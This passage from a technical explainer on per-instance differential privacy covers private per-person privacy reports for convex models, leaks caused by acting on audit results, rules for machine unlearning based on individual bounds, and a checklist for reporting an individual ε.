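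Another approach is to publish a function that lets people compute their privacy loss from their own data, whether or not they were in the training set. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* develops one for models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Training adds a random linear term to the loss and finds the exact minimum. Apart from the released model, a person's privacy loss depends on the other records through only two quantities. One is the person's leverage, which measures how unusual their features are. The other is the inner product of their gradient with the gradient of the whole objective before the random term is added.

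The paper bounds both quantities without looking at the data again. At the released minimum, the gradient of the objective exactly cancels the random term, so the known noise level limits the gradient's likely size. The strength of the regularisation limits the leverage. The resulting reports cause no additional privacy loss, and people can't learn more about others by comparing their reports.

The company can make the reports more accurate by also releasing noisy versions of the two quantities. In an experiment with 30,000 credit card clients and a total ε of 1, this left an ε of only 0.2 for the model itself. With the extra privacy losses counted, the more accurate reports had no advantage over the ones that add no privacy loss.

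The method doesn't cover neural networks trained with DP-SGD, which have neither a convex loss nor an exact minimum. A company could get a similar result by publishing every intermediate model and the training settings, so people could compute their own gradient norms. The DP-SGD proof already assumes attackers see those models.

### Acting on an audit

*Gradients Look Alike* distinguishes an internal audit from one that changes training. In an internal audit, a hospital calculates the individual values, keeps them to itself and releases the model it would have released anyway, so the model's guarantee is unaffected. If the hospital changes the training data or the algorithm because of what it found, the released model also depends on the data through those values.

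Suppose the hospital drops every patient whose ε exceeds 5 and trains again. With Ana in the data, her ε is 6 and Ben's is 4.9, so the hospital drops Ana and keeps Ben. Without Ana, the first model fits Ben less well, so his ε is 5.1 and the hospital drops him. An attacker who can tell that the final model used Ben's record therefore learns that Ana was in the original dataset. Privacy accounting for the second run alone would miss this leak and give Ana an ε of zero, because that run never used her record.

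The hospital can repair this guarantee if the first run also used DP-SGD and the decision about each patient depends only on the first run's models and that patient's record. It must then count the worst-case privacy loss of both runs. Two runs of the 100-step example have a combined ε of 7.8, compared with 5.3 for one. If the first run had no privacy protection, there is no such limit on what the selection reveals about Ana.

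When a decision depends directly on the whole dataset, counting both runs is not enough. If the hospital adjusts the noise until the largest individual ε is 5, it makes the same mistake as a programmer who matches the noise to the largest gradient. If it releases the model only when nobody's ε exceeds 5, the release reveals something about every patient. Such decisions should use noisy statistics, such as the private quantiles, and include their privacy loss. The same applies to collecting more data from groups with high ε, which Yu and colleagues suggest to reduce unequal protection. A privacy filter is also safe, because Feldman and Zrnic's privacy proof covers its rule for dropping examples.

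### Deleting an example from a trained model

The main proposed use of individual values is machine unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model on request. Retraining from scratch without the example does this exactly but may take too much computation. If the example's per-instance bound is small enough, the existing model already satisfies approximate unlearning, because training without the example would give nearly the same distribution of models.

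This use needs a bound on whole distributions, so an output-specific value for one trajectory is not enough. It needs the bound in only one direction, because the aim is for no outcome to be much more likely under the kept model than under a retrained one. For the expected-cost bound, this is the direction that one set of runs on the full dataset can estimate for every example.

*Gradients Look Alike* proposes a rule for handling a series of deletion requests. The company sets a limit β on the Rényi divergence between the model it keeps and one retrained without the deleted examples. At each request, it combines the divergence from earlier requests with the new example's bound. If the result is at most β, it keeps the model. Otherwise, it retrains without any of the deleted examples and resets the accumulated divergence to zero.

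Divergences of this kind do not simply add up. The rule uses the inequality

D_α(P‖R) ≤ (α − ½)/(α − 1) · D_{2α}(P‖Q) + D_{2α−1}(Q‖R),

where P is the distribution of the kept model, Q the one for retraining before the latest request and R the one for retraining after it. The first divergence on the right has twice the order, so each further request doubles the order at which the company must know the oldest bound.

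The combined bound therefore grows quickly with each deletion request. Suppose people with gradient norm 0.2 in the 100-step example ask for deletion one after another, and the company sets β at order 8. The bound is 0.3 after one request, 0.64 after two, 1.7 after three, 3.8 after four and 8.1 after five. With random batches and little noise, RDP values rise much faster with the order, so the company might have to retrain after very few requests.

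Checking the rule also requires estimating a per-instance bound, which takes several training runs, whereas exact deletion of the example takes one. Each deletion changes the dataset, so the old estimates no longer strictly apply. *Gradients Look Alike* acknowledges that the rule does not yet save any computation and presents this as a reason to look for estimates that require less of it. The rule also creates a privacy problem, because an outsider who sees the model change right after someone's deletion request can infer that this person's bound was probably large.

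A small bound also makes deletion hard to check. A company could truthfully say that training without the example might well have produced the same models, and an auditor who saw only those models could not prove that the company had used the example.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues use the bounds to decide how much further training a deletion needs, instead of whether to retrain. They analyse noisy gradient descent that continues on the remaining data. The divergence caused by the deleted example shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the number required grows only logarithmically with the example's privacy loss. When that loss dominates the formula, an example with a hundredth of the loss needs a fixed number fewer steps, not 99% fewer.

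The proof requires a smooth loss with bounded gradients. It also leaves an error that further steps do not remove, because the original training stopped before its distribution of models had settled.

In their experiments, sets of images with higher privacy losses took longer to remove. This held for noisy training, ordinary training, and a variant that pushes small weights towards zero. They measured removal by accuracy on the removed images, a membership inference attack, and a test for remaining traces of a noise pattern planted in the images. They counted removal as complete when a measure came within 5% of its value for a model trained without the images.

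Another test mixed the weights of the original model with those of a model retrained without the images, in different proportions. The error rose along the path between the two models, and it rose more for the sets of images with higher privacy losses. After further training, the rise was about the same as between two independently retrained models. This is good evidence that privacy losses predict how much work it takes to remove a set of images, but it does not guarantee that any particular image has been removed.

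*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* provides a certificate for unlearning and sets the noise added during removal according to the example being deleted. An example with little influence needs less noise, so the model keeps more of its accuracy. If the original training was also noisy, that noise contributes to the certificate, but it makes the example's gradients random, so the bound on them holds only with a certain probability. The same problem applies to models trained with DP-SGD. Because the removal noise depends on the example, anyone able to measure that noise could also learn how influential the deleted record was.

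### A checklist for reporting an individual ε

Anyone who reports an individual ε should answer these questions alongside it:

1. Which definition does it use: one observed trajectory, one fixed dataset, or a budget that the algorithm enforces for everybody?
2. Did the program use exact gradient norms, clip each gradient to its recorded norm, or estimate the norms from occasional measurements?
3. Did the code use Poisson sampling and a constant divisor, and does ε include the privacy loss from choosing C?
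4. Who will see the value, and did the program need other people's records or extra training runs to calculate it?
5. Will anyone drop examples, change the noise, withhold the model or refuse to retrain because of it, and which guarantee covers that decision?
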